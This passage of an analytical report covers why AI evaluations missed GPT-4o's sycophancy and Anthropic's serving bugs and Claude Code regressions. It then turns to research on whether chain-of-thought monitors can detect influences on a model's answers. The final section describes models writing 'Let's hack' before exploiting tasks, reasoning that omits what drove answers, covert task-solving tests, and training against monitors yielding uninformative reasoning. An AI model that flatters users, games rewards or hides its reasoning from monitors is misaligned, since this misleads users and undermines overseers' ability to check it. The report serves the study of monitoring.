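The strongest evidence that they do comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, who ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. These are the estimated effects of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale:

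| Rating | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Live chat, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the same replies higher, and the replies made them less willing to repair a relationship. They often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". A friendlier or more neutral tone made no difference to how they judged the conflict, so making a chatbot sound less gushing would not remove the effect.

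The comparison was stark, however. In the live chat described in their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have disliked the second chatbot's severity more than they liked the first one's praise. The team had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval. The conflicts in the live chat were also deliberately ambiguous, so those participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

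Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found nearly the opposite. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat. The ordinary chatbot favoured arguments for the user's side, yet it moved choices away from the initial leaning by 0.22 standard deviations on average. On tasks with a correct answer, it made people more accurate. Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

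In a third experiment, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When offered a choice, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

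These results are compatible if people like validation only up to a point, and want more of it when they talk about themselves than when they choose an investment. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already be close to the level users like best. OpenAI's A/B test compared two versions of a working product, so it resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment more than Cheng's. Their results suggest that the extra flattery may not have raised approval. If it did, the reason may be that people use ChatGPT for personal matters much more than the experiment's participants did. Otherwise, other improvements in the update may have outweighed the flattery.

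An average would also hide disagreement among users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) sorted online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings in about 10%, which would nearly cancel out in an average.

### Was it only a missing test?

The incident can be read as a simple omission in testing. Researchers had published tests for sycophancy by 2023, OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it, and the company's staff had discussed the risk for GPT-4o, but the release process included no test for it. On this reading, nothing about the mechanism was hidden, and the remedy is to add the test.

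This classification is right. The flattery could be measured in the answers, so the blind spot was incidental in Bajaj's terms. Comparing the old and new versions on a few dozen suitable prompts might well have caught it before the trial. Engineers could have looked for the cause even earlier, before training on the combined reward, by checking whether it scored the frank or the flattering answer higher in sample pairs.

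The company had no test for sycophancy, but it felt confident enough to overrule its testers because the approval data favored the update. A missing arithmetic test could also have let a worse model through, but a decline in arithmetic would not have raised users' approval. Adding a sycophancy test addresses only one such fault, and users may reward others that no one has thought to test for, such as false confidence. A developer who trains a model on approval therefore needs some checks that do not depend on approval, as well as a test for each known fault. The sycophancy test would also become less useful if its score were part of the reward, since the model could then learn to satisfy the test.

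### What OpenAI changed, and how researchers measure sycophancy

OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users opt in to an early test phase, and announce even subtle updates. These commitments address the decision to release the update as well as the missing measurement of sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement had also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is less convincing. Cheng's participants were more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so long-term satisfaction might contain the same bias as a click.

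When Cheng's study appeared in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did not comment on it directly but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, according to *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, an Associated Press report on ScienceAlert. There is little independent evidence of improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard questions to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

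That last figure comes from one of three methods now in use. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model rate the transcripts of their participants' chats, and compared how often the chatbot raised an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning and when it opposed that leaning. For the 54 other models, they used two standard opening messages per task, one for each leaning. The method doesn't require anyone to decide the right answer, because a balanced adviser should raise the same considerations whichever way the user leans.

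Cheng and colleagues instead calculate an action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = answers that approve of the user's action / (answers that approve + answers that disapprove)

Across 11 models, this rate was on average 49% higher than for human advisers. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The group included a GPT-4o version from November 2024, so the tendency to over-affirm predates the April update, and restoring an older version would not necessarily remove it. The rate counts only answers that clearly approve or clearly disapprove. For the typical model, that was only 885 of the answers to 3,027 general requests for advice. If a model stopped saying "you were right" and simply helped the user carry out the plan, its answers would not be counted, although many users would take the help as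 approval.

The third method is to ask people about sycophancy itself, not just whether they liked the answer, which is all a thumbs-up button records. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire with separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Its participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher than deliberately restrained ones. So people can recognize flattery when asked about it, at least in extreme cases.

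## Faults in serving Claude that benchmarks did not register

The flattery in GPT-4o came from the update itself, so it appeared on every machine that ran the update. Good weights can also produce bad answers if the software that runs them has a fault. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline, and the company took about a month to find and fix the first of the causes.

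### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate bugs in the systems that serve Claude. Claude runs on three kinds of chip (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium), and customers reach it through Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, but users should get equally good answers from all of them.

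| Fault | Start | Models | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix from September 4, complete on Anthropic's own platform by September 16 |
| Nonsensical tokens became probable | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 28 (Opus), September 2 (Sonnet) |
| The most probable token could vanish | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4 (Haiku), September 12 (Opus 3) |

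The first bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. These requests got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why the servers handled them badly. At first the bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share was 16%.

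About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many people. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 30% of users who sent 45 messages would be affected at least once. The chances were not independent, because the routing was "sticky" and follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

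Counting the short requests sent to long-context servers would have caught this bug at its cause. No short requests belonged there, so any count above zero meant a fault, and nobody would have had to judge an answer. Anthropic later worked out the share of misrouted requests hour by hour, so the records probably existed and the blind spot was avoidable.

The second bug came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers. It could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an answer to an English question, or an obvious syntax error in a program. An earlier notice, which Willison quotes, attributes a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4.1, from August 25 to 28, to an update of the software that runs the model. The dates match, so this was probably the same bug. If so, Anthropic removed it from Opus in under three days, but it remained in Sonnet 4 for another five.

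### How a workaround hid the compiler bug

The third bug was in the step that chooses the next token. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of these at random. The model is spread over many chips, so the ranking has to combine numbers from different chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting that should always select that token. They added a workaround for this case.

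They later traced the problem to rounding. The models computed probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. As a result, two steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. In a simplified example, a probability of 0.4010 becomes 0.4004 in bfloat16. If one step records 0.4010 as the highest value and the next keeps only tokens whose rounded probability is at least 0.4010, it drops the most probable token.

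In late August 2025, the engineers deployed code that fixed the rounding. They also removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had also been compensating for, without anyone knowing. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens with an approximate method, known as approximate top-k, which should make mistakes only among the least probable of them. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

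The bug was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. ByteDance's engineers had the same trouble with defective GPUs. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method, whose performance penalty was much smaller than it had once been.

A workaround corrects the behaviour but leaves the cause in place, so it removes the evidence of the cause. The engineers could have kept the workaround for a while alongside the new code and counted how often it still changed the output. If it ever did, they would have known that the rounding was not the whole problem.

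### Why the evaluations showed so little

Before a change goes live, Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also spot-check the change and try it on a small group first. Anthropic reports no sign of trouble in the servers themselves, which fits what *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in serving language models, calls a silent failure.

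Anthropic said it was slow to detect the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A programming agent that writes a syntax error can run the program, read the error message and correct the line. The benchmark then counts the task as solved, although a user would have waited longer and used more tokens. Counting corrections as well as solved tasks might have revealed the difference.

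Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and the model solves 80% of them. The standard error, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a real decline of one or two points can be hard to distinguish from chance. Using the same tasks both times reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, because the model generates tokens partly at random.

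The bugs were also hard to diagnose. Each one produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Privacy rules limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The company had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When complaints spiked on August 29, the engineers did not immediately think of that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

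### What an average does to a small fault

The first bug would have been hard to detect in its early weeks, even with a perfect evaluation of all traffic. Anthropic has not published how much worse the affected answers were, so the following calculation is illustrative. If requests normally succeed 80% of the time and those sent to the wrong servers lose 10 percentage points, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the average success rate by 0.008 × 10 = 0.08 points, from 80% to 79.92%.

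To find out how many requests would reveal this, let p be the normal success rate, f the share of requests with the fault, d the loss in success for those requests, and n the number of requests in each of two samples, one from before the fault and one from after. The difference between the samples has a standard error of roughly √(2p(1 − p)/n). For the expected fall, f × d, to equal two standard errors, n must be

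n = 8p(1 − p) / (f × d)².

With p = 0.8, f = 0.008 and d = 0.1, the formula gives 1.28 / 0.0008², or 2 million requests in each sample. If we compare the two pools of servers directly, every request in one sample has the fault and none in the other does, so f is 1. The formula then gives 128 requests per sample, or about 150 after allowing for the larger variation at 70% success.

| Comparison | Expected difference | Requests needed in each sample |
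|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% with the fault | 0.08 points | 2,000,000 |
| All traffic, 16% with the fault | 1.6 points | 5,000 |
| One server pool against the other | 10 points | 150 |

The share f is squared in the formula, so detecting a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes a sample a hundred times as large. Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold, because a test would still miss a real fall of that size about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes a sample roughly twice as large.

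Claude handles millions of requests, which is enough, but ordinary requests aren't labeled as successes or failures, and evaluating 4 million of them would be expensive. The mix of questions also changes from week to week, which could easily move the average by more than 0.08 points. Sending the same 150 test tasks to each pool avoids both problems.

But someone has to choose the right comparison in advance. Engineers could divide the traffic by chip, model, region, request length or software version. If they ran 100 such comparisons with an alarm at two standard errors, they would get four or five false alarms by chance. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5% and increases the number of tasks needed to only about 450 per pool. Searching through many narrow comparisons still takes far less testing than measuring the average precisely.

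### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another set of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Each change had a sensible purpose and was made in the product around the models. The models and the systems that serve them were working properly this time.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Purpose | Result |
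|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to a session | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Less wordy answers | A 3% drop in one evaluation |

The effort setting determines how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Its tests had shown that medium gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company underestimated how much the lower intelligence would matter to users. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed with the default. The company later called the switch to medium "the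 wrong tradeoff".

The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, which lets the model see why it edited a file or ran a command. The service also caches text it has already processed, which saves the time and money of processing it again, but the cached text expires after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* repeats an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which returning to a session of 900,000 tokens after an hour could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance. Anthropic decided to shorten such sessions by removing the old reasoning once.

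The program instead removed Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

The bug passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so short tests could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

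The bug did cause repeated cache misses, because removing text from the conversation made the cached copy useless. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users' allowances ran out unusually fast. Comparing cache misses in sessions with and without an idle hour would probably have revealed the bug. Counting the blocks of reasoning in each request would be an even more direct check, since the count should grow again after the single planned removal but stayed at one under the bug.

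The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

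Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how noisy they were. If an unchanged model is run on 20 independent evaluations, the chance that its score falls by two or more standard errors on at least one of them is better than one in three. Both models dropped, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but 3% is a rough estimate of the harm.

### Could output statistics have raised the alarm?

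Users called Claude repetitive, and software can measure repetition without knowing the right answer. But a monitor that treats stable replies as a sign of quality can record an improvement while accuracy falls. In an experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns of a dialogue to 8% in turns 81 to 100. A score for the stability of its replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the same turns, because the replies became more alike as they got worse.

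Pandey's *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) recommends monitoring the diversity of outputs for a related reason. In its main example, accuracy stays between 86% and 88% for five weeks while the outputs shrink from 20 categories to three. This is a simulation in which Pandey set the accuracy in advance, so it illustrates such a failure but is not evidence that one occurred. The diversity score, which is just the number of categories divided by each week's 100 outputs, falls from 0.200 to 0.030. Entropy, another proposed measure, misses part of the collapse. It is 0.965 in the first week and 0.973 in the fourth, when only eight categories remain, apparently because the calculation adjusts for the number of categories still in use.

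Pandey also describes a real recommendation system that was repetitive for one to two weeks before a diversity audit confirmed the problem, but gives no figures. For Claude Code, the number of reasoning blocks would have been a better monitor than any of these statistics, because the correct number is known.

### User reports as a detector

In both years, users noticed the decline before Anthropic's evaluations did. In *Model output quality*, a status notice of September 9, 2025, the company thanked them for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. In 2026 it gave similar credit to people who had used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples. User approval had been a misleading measure of GPT-4o because people may enjoy flattery, but they don't enjoy a broken program or an assistant that forgets what it is doing.

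However, users complain even when nothing is broken, and a small fault barely changes the overall complaint rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally leads to a complaint, but one in 200 does on the faulty servers, which handle 0.8% of requests. The overall rate then rises from 0.100% to 0.103%. This may be why the reports of early August were, in Anthropic's words, "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". The company used nearly the same phrase about March 2026.

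Some complaints that a model has declined have no fault behind them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", while OpenAI denied any significant change to its released models. Outside tests rarely settle such disputes. In April 2026 a benchmark seemed to confirm that Claude had declined, but according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the scores came from different sets of tasks. He found only small differences on the tasks that overlapped.

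Users are also better at noticing a symptom than at naming its cause. The most detailed complaint of 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Her analysis, which benvanik posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, links the decline to a February update that hid Claude's reasoning from view. Cherny, writing as bcherny, replied that the update changed only how the thinking was displayed.

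Anthropic's later explanation supports the complaint but not the diagnosis. It also doesn't fully account for the timing because, according to the analysis, the work began getting worse in February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Either something else contributed or the early decline was partly chance. The evidence for January is thin because most of that month's logs had been lost and only summaries remained.

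Anthropic was slow to accept that it had caused a problem. It first pointed out that it had announced the changes in its public changelog, Fortune (2026) reported. It acknowledged the three missteps only on April 23, after it had reversed all of them.

A complaint is much more useful when engineers can connect it to a server, a software version and a session. They can then compare complaint rates between groups, as with the test tasks, and the fivefold difference in the example above would stand out. In November 2026, Anthropic asked users with unfinished tasks to send their session identifiers, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Asking users for identifiers also eases the privacy problem, since they choose which session to share.

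The same report describes a case where complaints would have been a poor way to detect the problem. Anthropic had denied in both postmortems that it deliberately made its models worse, but for two days in June 2026 it secretly restricted requests to its Fable 5 model about developing advanced language models. The restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic, so even if every one of those requests had failed, an average success rate of 80% would have fallen by only 0.024 percentage points. Anthropic has since called the secrecy a mistake and now shows a message when it blocks a request.

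Reports also depend on someone watching. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person at the keyboard notices a drop in quality and can correct it, whereas in an automated pipeline it may not become apparent until three tasks later. As more agents work unattended, people will promptly report fewer of their faults.

### Would the first set of fixes have caught the second set of faults?

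The promises in the two postmortems follow closely from the faults that Anthropic had just found:

| | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | More sensitive ones that distinguish working from broken implementations | A broad set for each model and every change to Claude Code's system prompt |
| Conditions of use | Continuous evaluation on the real production systems | More employees on the exact public version of Claude Code |
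| Releases | Tests for unexpected characters | Trial periods, gradual rollouts and better automated code review |
| User reports | Tools for investigating them while protecting privacy | A dedicated account on X to explain product decisions |

The first set would have helped least with the effort setting. Anthropic already knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results. A more sensitive evaluation would have measured the difference more precisely, but it could not have shown how long customers were willing to wait for a better answer. A gradual rollout, promised in 2026, might have shown this.

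Continuous evaluation of the production systems would probably have missed the lost reasoning as well. The API, the interface through which programs use the model, handled Claude Code's requests correctly. A test task sent straight to the API would have kept its full history and passed. A test could catch the bug only if it used the public version of Claude Code, left a session idle for more than an hour and then continued for several turns. Anthropic's 2026 promise to put more staff on the public version makes it more likely that someone will run into such a bug, but this still depends on chance. Automated review may do better. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and all the relevant code, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. However, this is one success on a bug already known to exist, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false warnings the reviewer gives.

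The length limits are the most doubtful case. A more sensitive evaluation could have detected a 3% drop, but only if it included the kind of task that was affected. The 2025 evaluations were also designed for a different purpose, to show whether an implementation was working or broken. The same model should give equally good answers on a TPU and a GPU, but a new system prompt is supposed to change the answers, so someone has to decide which differences are harmful.

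## Written reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but this text can omit a fact that changed the answer, even on problems the model cannot solve without reasoning. Anyone deciding whether a changed answer is harmful will want to know why the model gave it, and the chain of thought seems to provide this information. Developers also use a second model to read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour.

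*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to still read a model's written reasoning. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the final answer, so a model can write down an intention in its reasoning that would lower its reward if it appeared in the answer.

On hard tasks, a model may also have to write out its reasoning. A transformer, the design used in nearly all leading language models, passes each token through a fixed series of layers. Results from the last layers can return to the first ones only through the text the model writes. A long series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, the model could do without the text but often writes out its reasoning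 anyway. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a weaker basis for monitoring than the need to write on hard tasks.

The chain of thought is closer to the mechanism than the answer is, but it is still text that the model generates. The computation takes place in the activations, and the next case covers monitors that read those directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore distinguishes a faithful chain of thought, which reflects the model's actual reasoning, from a monitorable one, which a monitor can use to tell whether the model is doing something dangerous. A chain of thought that leaves out most of a calculation might still be monitorable if it reveals, for example, a planned theft.

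### Outcome, process and influence

A monitor can try to predict several different things from the reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, distinguish outcome, process and influence, following an earlier study by Guan and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*. At the online shop, the questions might look like this:

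| Property | What the monitor has to predict | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A feature of the answer | Did the assistant promise a refund that the policy rules out? |
| Process | The steps the model took | Did it work out how many days had passed since the purchase? |
| Influence | What made the model answer as it did | Did the customer's threat of a bad review change the answer? |

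An employee can check the answer about the refund against the policy, but no record shows whether the threat influenced the answer. Sometimes that influence is the only thing worth knowing. If a model gives wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge, the answers themselves do no harm, but it matters a great deal whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it.

### How to measure an influence

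Bürger and colleagues establish influence by experiment, so they don't have to trust what the model writes. They give a model the same problem many times with a certain fact in the prompt, and many times without it. In a medical case, they might delete the sentence that states the patient's sex. They then count how often the model reaches a target answer, which in the medical tasks is the correct diagnosis:

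- p₁₁ is the share of target answers when the prompt contains the fact and the model reasons first.
- p₀₁ is the share when the prompt lacks the fact and the model reasons first.
- p₁₀ is the share when the prompt contains the fact and the model has to answer at once.

The influence rate is

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁,

or zero if the fact makes the target answer less common. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 500 of 1,000 attempts with the fact and in 300 of 1,000 without it. Then p₁₁ = 0.50, p₀₁ = 0.30 and R = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The fact must have contributed to at least 200 of the 500 correct answers. The true number could be higher, because the model may also have used the fact in the 300 answers that it would have got right anyway. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, under the name "excess fraction", to attribute cases of a disease to an exposure.

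The articulation rate is the share of the correct answers whose reasoning treats the fact as a factor. The monitorability score compares the two rates:

score = min(1, articulation rate / R).

If the fact appears in 2% of the correct answers, the score is 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05. In the example, the fact appears in 10 chains of thought but mattered in at least 200. A score of 1 means only that the fact appears at least as often as this minimum.

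The method cannot identify which 200 answers depended on the fact. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so a single answer may change after the deletion even if the fact was irrelevant. The score therefore applies only to a large set of answers.

Bürger and colleagues score only cases where the fact raises the share of target answers by more than eight percentage points. Using the same answers to choose and score the cases would favour those in which chance had exaggerated the effect, making R too high and the score too low. They therefore generate one batch of 1,000 answers to choose the cases and another to score them.

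A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classifies each chain of thought as using the fact or merely repeating it along with the rest of the patient's data. The team labelled 30 chains by hand, producing 498 labels, and the model's classifications matched 93% to 95% of them on each task.

### Four levels of necessity

Researchers had known for years that models' written reasoning leaves out influences on their answers. If a prompt suggests an answer to a multiple-choice question, for instance, a model may adopt it and then write a justification that doesn't mention the hint. Emmons and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Bürger and colleagues, explained such failures by arguing that the models in these tests did not need to reason in writing. They could have computed the answer internally and then written the chain of thought as a rationalization. Emmons and colleagues argued that when a task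 requires written reasoning, a monitor can rely on it.

Bürger and colleagues object that a model may need its reasoning for one part of a task and not for the part that interests the monitor. They replace the simple division with four levels, each of which includes the requirements of those above it in the table:

| Level | Requirement | Example: does the patient's age influence a diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
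| 0 | None | The case is so easy that the model could diagnose it at once |
| 1 | The model needs the reasoning to reach the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values first, but can then take age into account in a single step |
| 2 | The factor cannot take effect separately from the reasoning | Age slightly shifts the model's judgment throughout the reasoning |
| 3.m | The factor itself requires at least m consecutive steps of computation, mainly devoted to it | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

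A case is at Level 1 if the model almost never gives the target answer without reasoning (p₁₀ below 0.01). Its written reasoning then cannot be a rationalization of an answer it already had. This test works only for hard questions with many possible answers, because a guess would otherwise succeed too often.

For Level 2, they take a chain of thought that the model wrote without the fact and find the earliest point where the model had settled on an answer. They then add the fact to the prompt, keep the chain and the model's internal state during it unchanged, and record the new answer. If the fact can influence the answer without going through the reasoning, the answer should shift about as much as in the main experiment. If it hardly shifts, the influence must mostly have passed through the reasoning.

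### What the models left out

The team tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, the largest with 31 billion weights. The main results are for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion:

| Task | What the model chooses | Influences that Qwen3-8B often left out |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions with a hint | One of the options | The hint, though the model did not need to reason |
| Thyroid disease | One of 10 conditions | Patient's sex, "query on thyroxine" |
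| DDXPlus, synthetic patients | One of 48 diagnoses | Patient's sex and age |
| Olympic athletes | One of 14 sports | Host city, but the result is not statistically significant |

The result is clearest in the thyroid task. One entry in the patient's record, "query on thyroxine", refers to a thyroid hormone that doctors also prescribe as a drug. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine entry at least 24%. The model almost never mentioned either influence, so both scores were close to zero. All these cases met the condition for Level 1. The two percentages apply only to the cases that passed the eight-point threshold, so they are not estimates for thyroid patients in general.

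The same two facts also reached Level 2 in the one patient group where the team tested this. Adding the patient's sex after the model had settled on an answer produced only about 7% of the original effect, and adding the thyroxine entry about 14%. So most of the influence worked through the chain of thought, but the text contained hardly any sign of it.

The model was not necessarily prejudiced or wrong. The normal range of a laboratory value can differ between men and women, and the model may simply have applied the right range without comment, as a doctor might. Bürger and colleagues also consider that a fact might subtly bias many steps, or that the model might reason about it internally without writing it down. They leave the question open. A monitor checking the text for an improper influence of the patient's sex would have found equally little under any of these explanations.

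Extending these results from benign tasks to dangerous behaviour is harder to justify. The models had no reason to conceal anything in these experiments, and they are small compared with the leading commercial ones. The score also depends on the assumption that a fact with a systematic effect is important enough to mention, although it might only change close decisions. False mentions aren't penalised, so a model that declared every fact influential would get a perfect 1. Testing larger models this way would take a lot of computing, since the experiments already took about 5,000 GPU hours.

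### Do longer computations become readable?

Emmons and colleagues measured perfect or nearly perfect monitorability on tasks that required reasoning. This does not contradict the thyroid results. Bürger and colleagues think that Emmons and colleagues' experiments very probably tested Level 3.m, where the model has to reason at length about what the monitor is looking for. They suspect that the chain of thought becomes monitorable there once m is large enough. That is plausible, but it will be hard to refute until somebody proposes a value for m, because one can always attribute a failure to an m that was too small.

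A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the idea. OpenAI told Astra, its most capable model at the time, to solve difficult maths problems covertly while it worked on a programming task. The model normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. A monitor that had access to both the reasoning and the actions detected the maths every time. OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier than it is for most monitors.

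A complicated plan should show up in the written reasoning, at least in current models, but monitors that read this reasoning may miss a bias, a preference or a decision to make less effort, because these may not need a plan.

### What the reasoning adds to the actions

Guan and colleagues built a set of evaluations to compare monitors that are given different parts of a model's work. One monitor gets only the actions and the final answer, another gets only the chain of thought, and a third gets everything. Each monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers check that answer against the known facts.

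They combine the results into a measure called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes it as a simple product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no good cases, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. Unlike the score in the thyroid experiments, this measure penalizes false alarms, but it requires cases where researchers know the behaviour did not occur. Bürger and colleagues argue that their experiments cannot reliably supply cases where they know influence was absent.

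OpenAI has since run these evaluations on its own models. It reports that monitors do substantially better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only actions, and that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues had found both. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports much lower scores for monitors that see only actions. In several of its examples, a small model's reasoning explicitly linked a cue in the prompt to the answer, but the final answer did not mention the cue.

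Models of similar size can differ greatly on influence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the language model Beam with another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at similar output lengths. The two were about equal on tests of process, but on one test of influence Beam scored about 0.90 and GLM-5.3-Flash between 0.5 and 0.6. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good result for one model, or for one kind of question, holds for another.

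Training affects these scores too. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to write what the monitor accepts without behaving any better.

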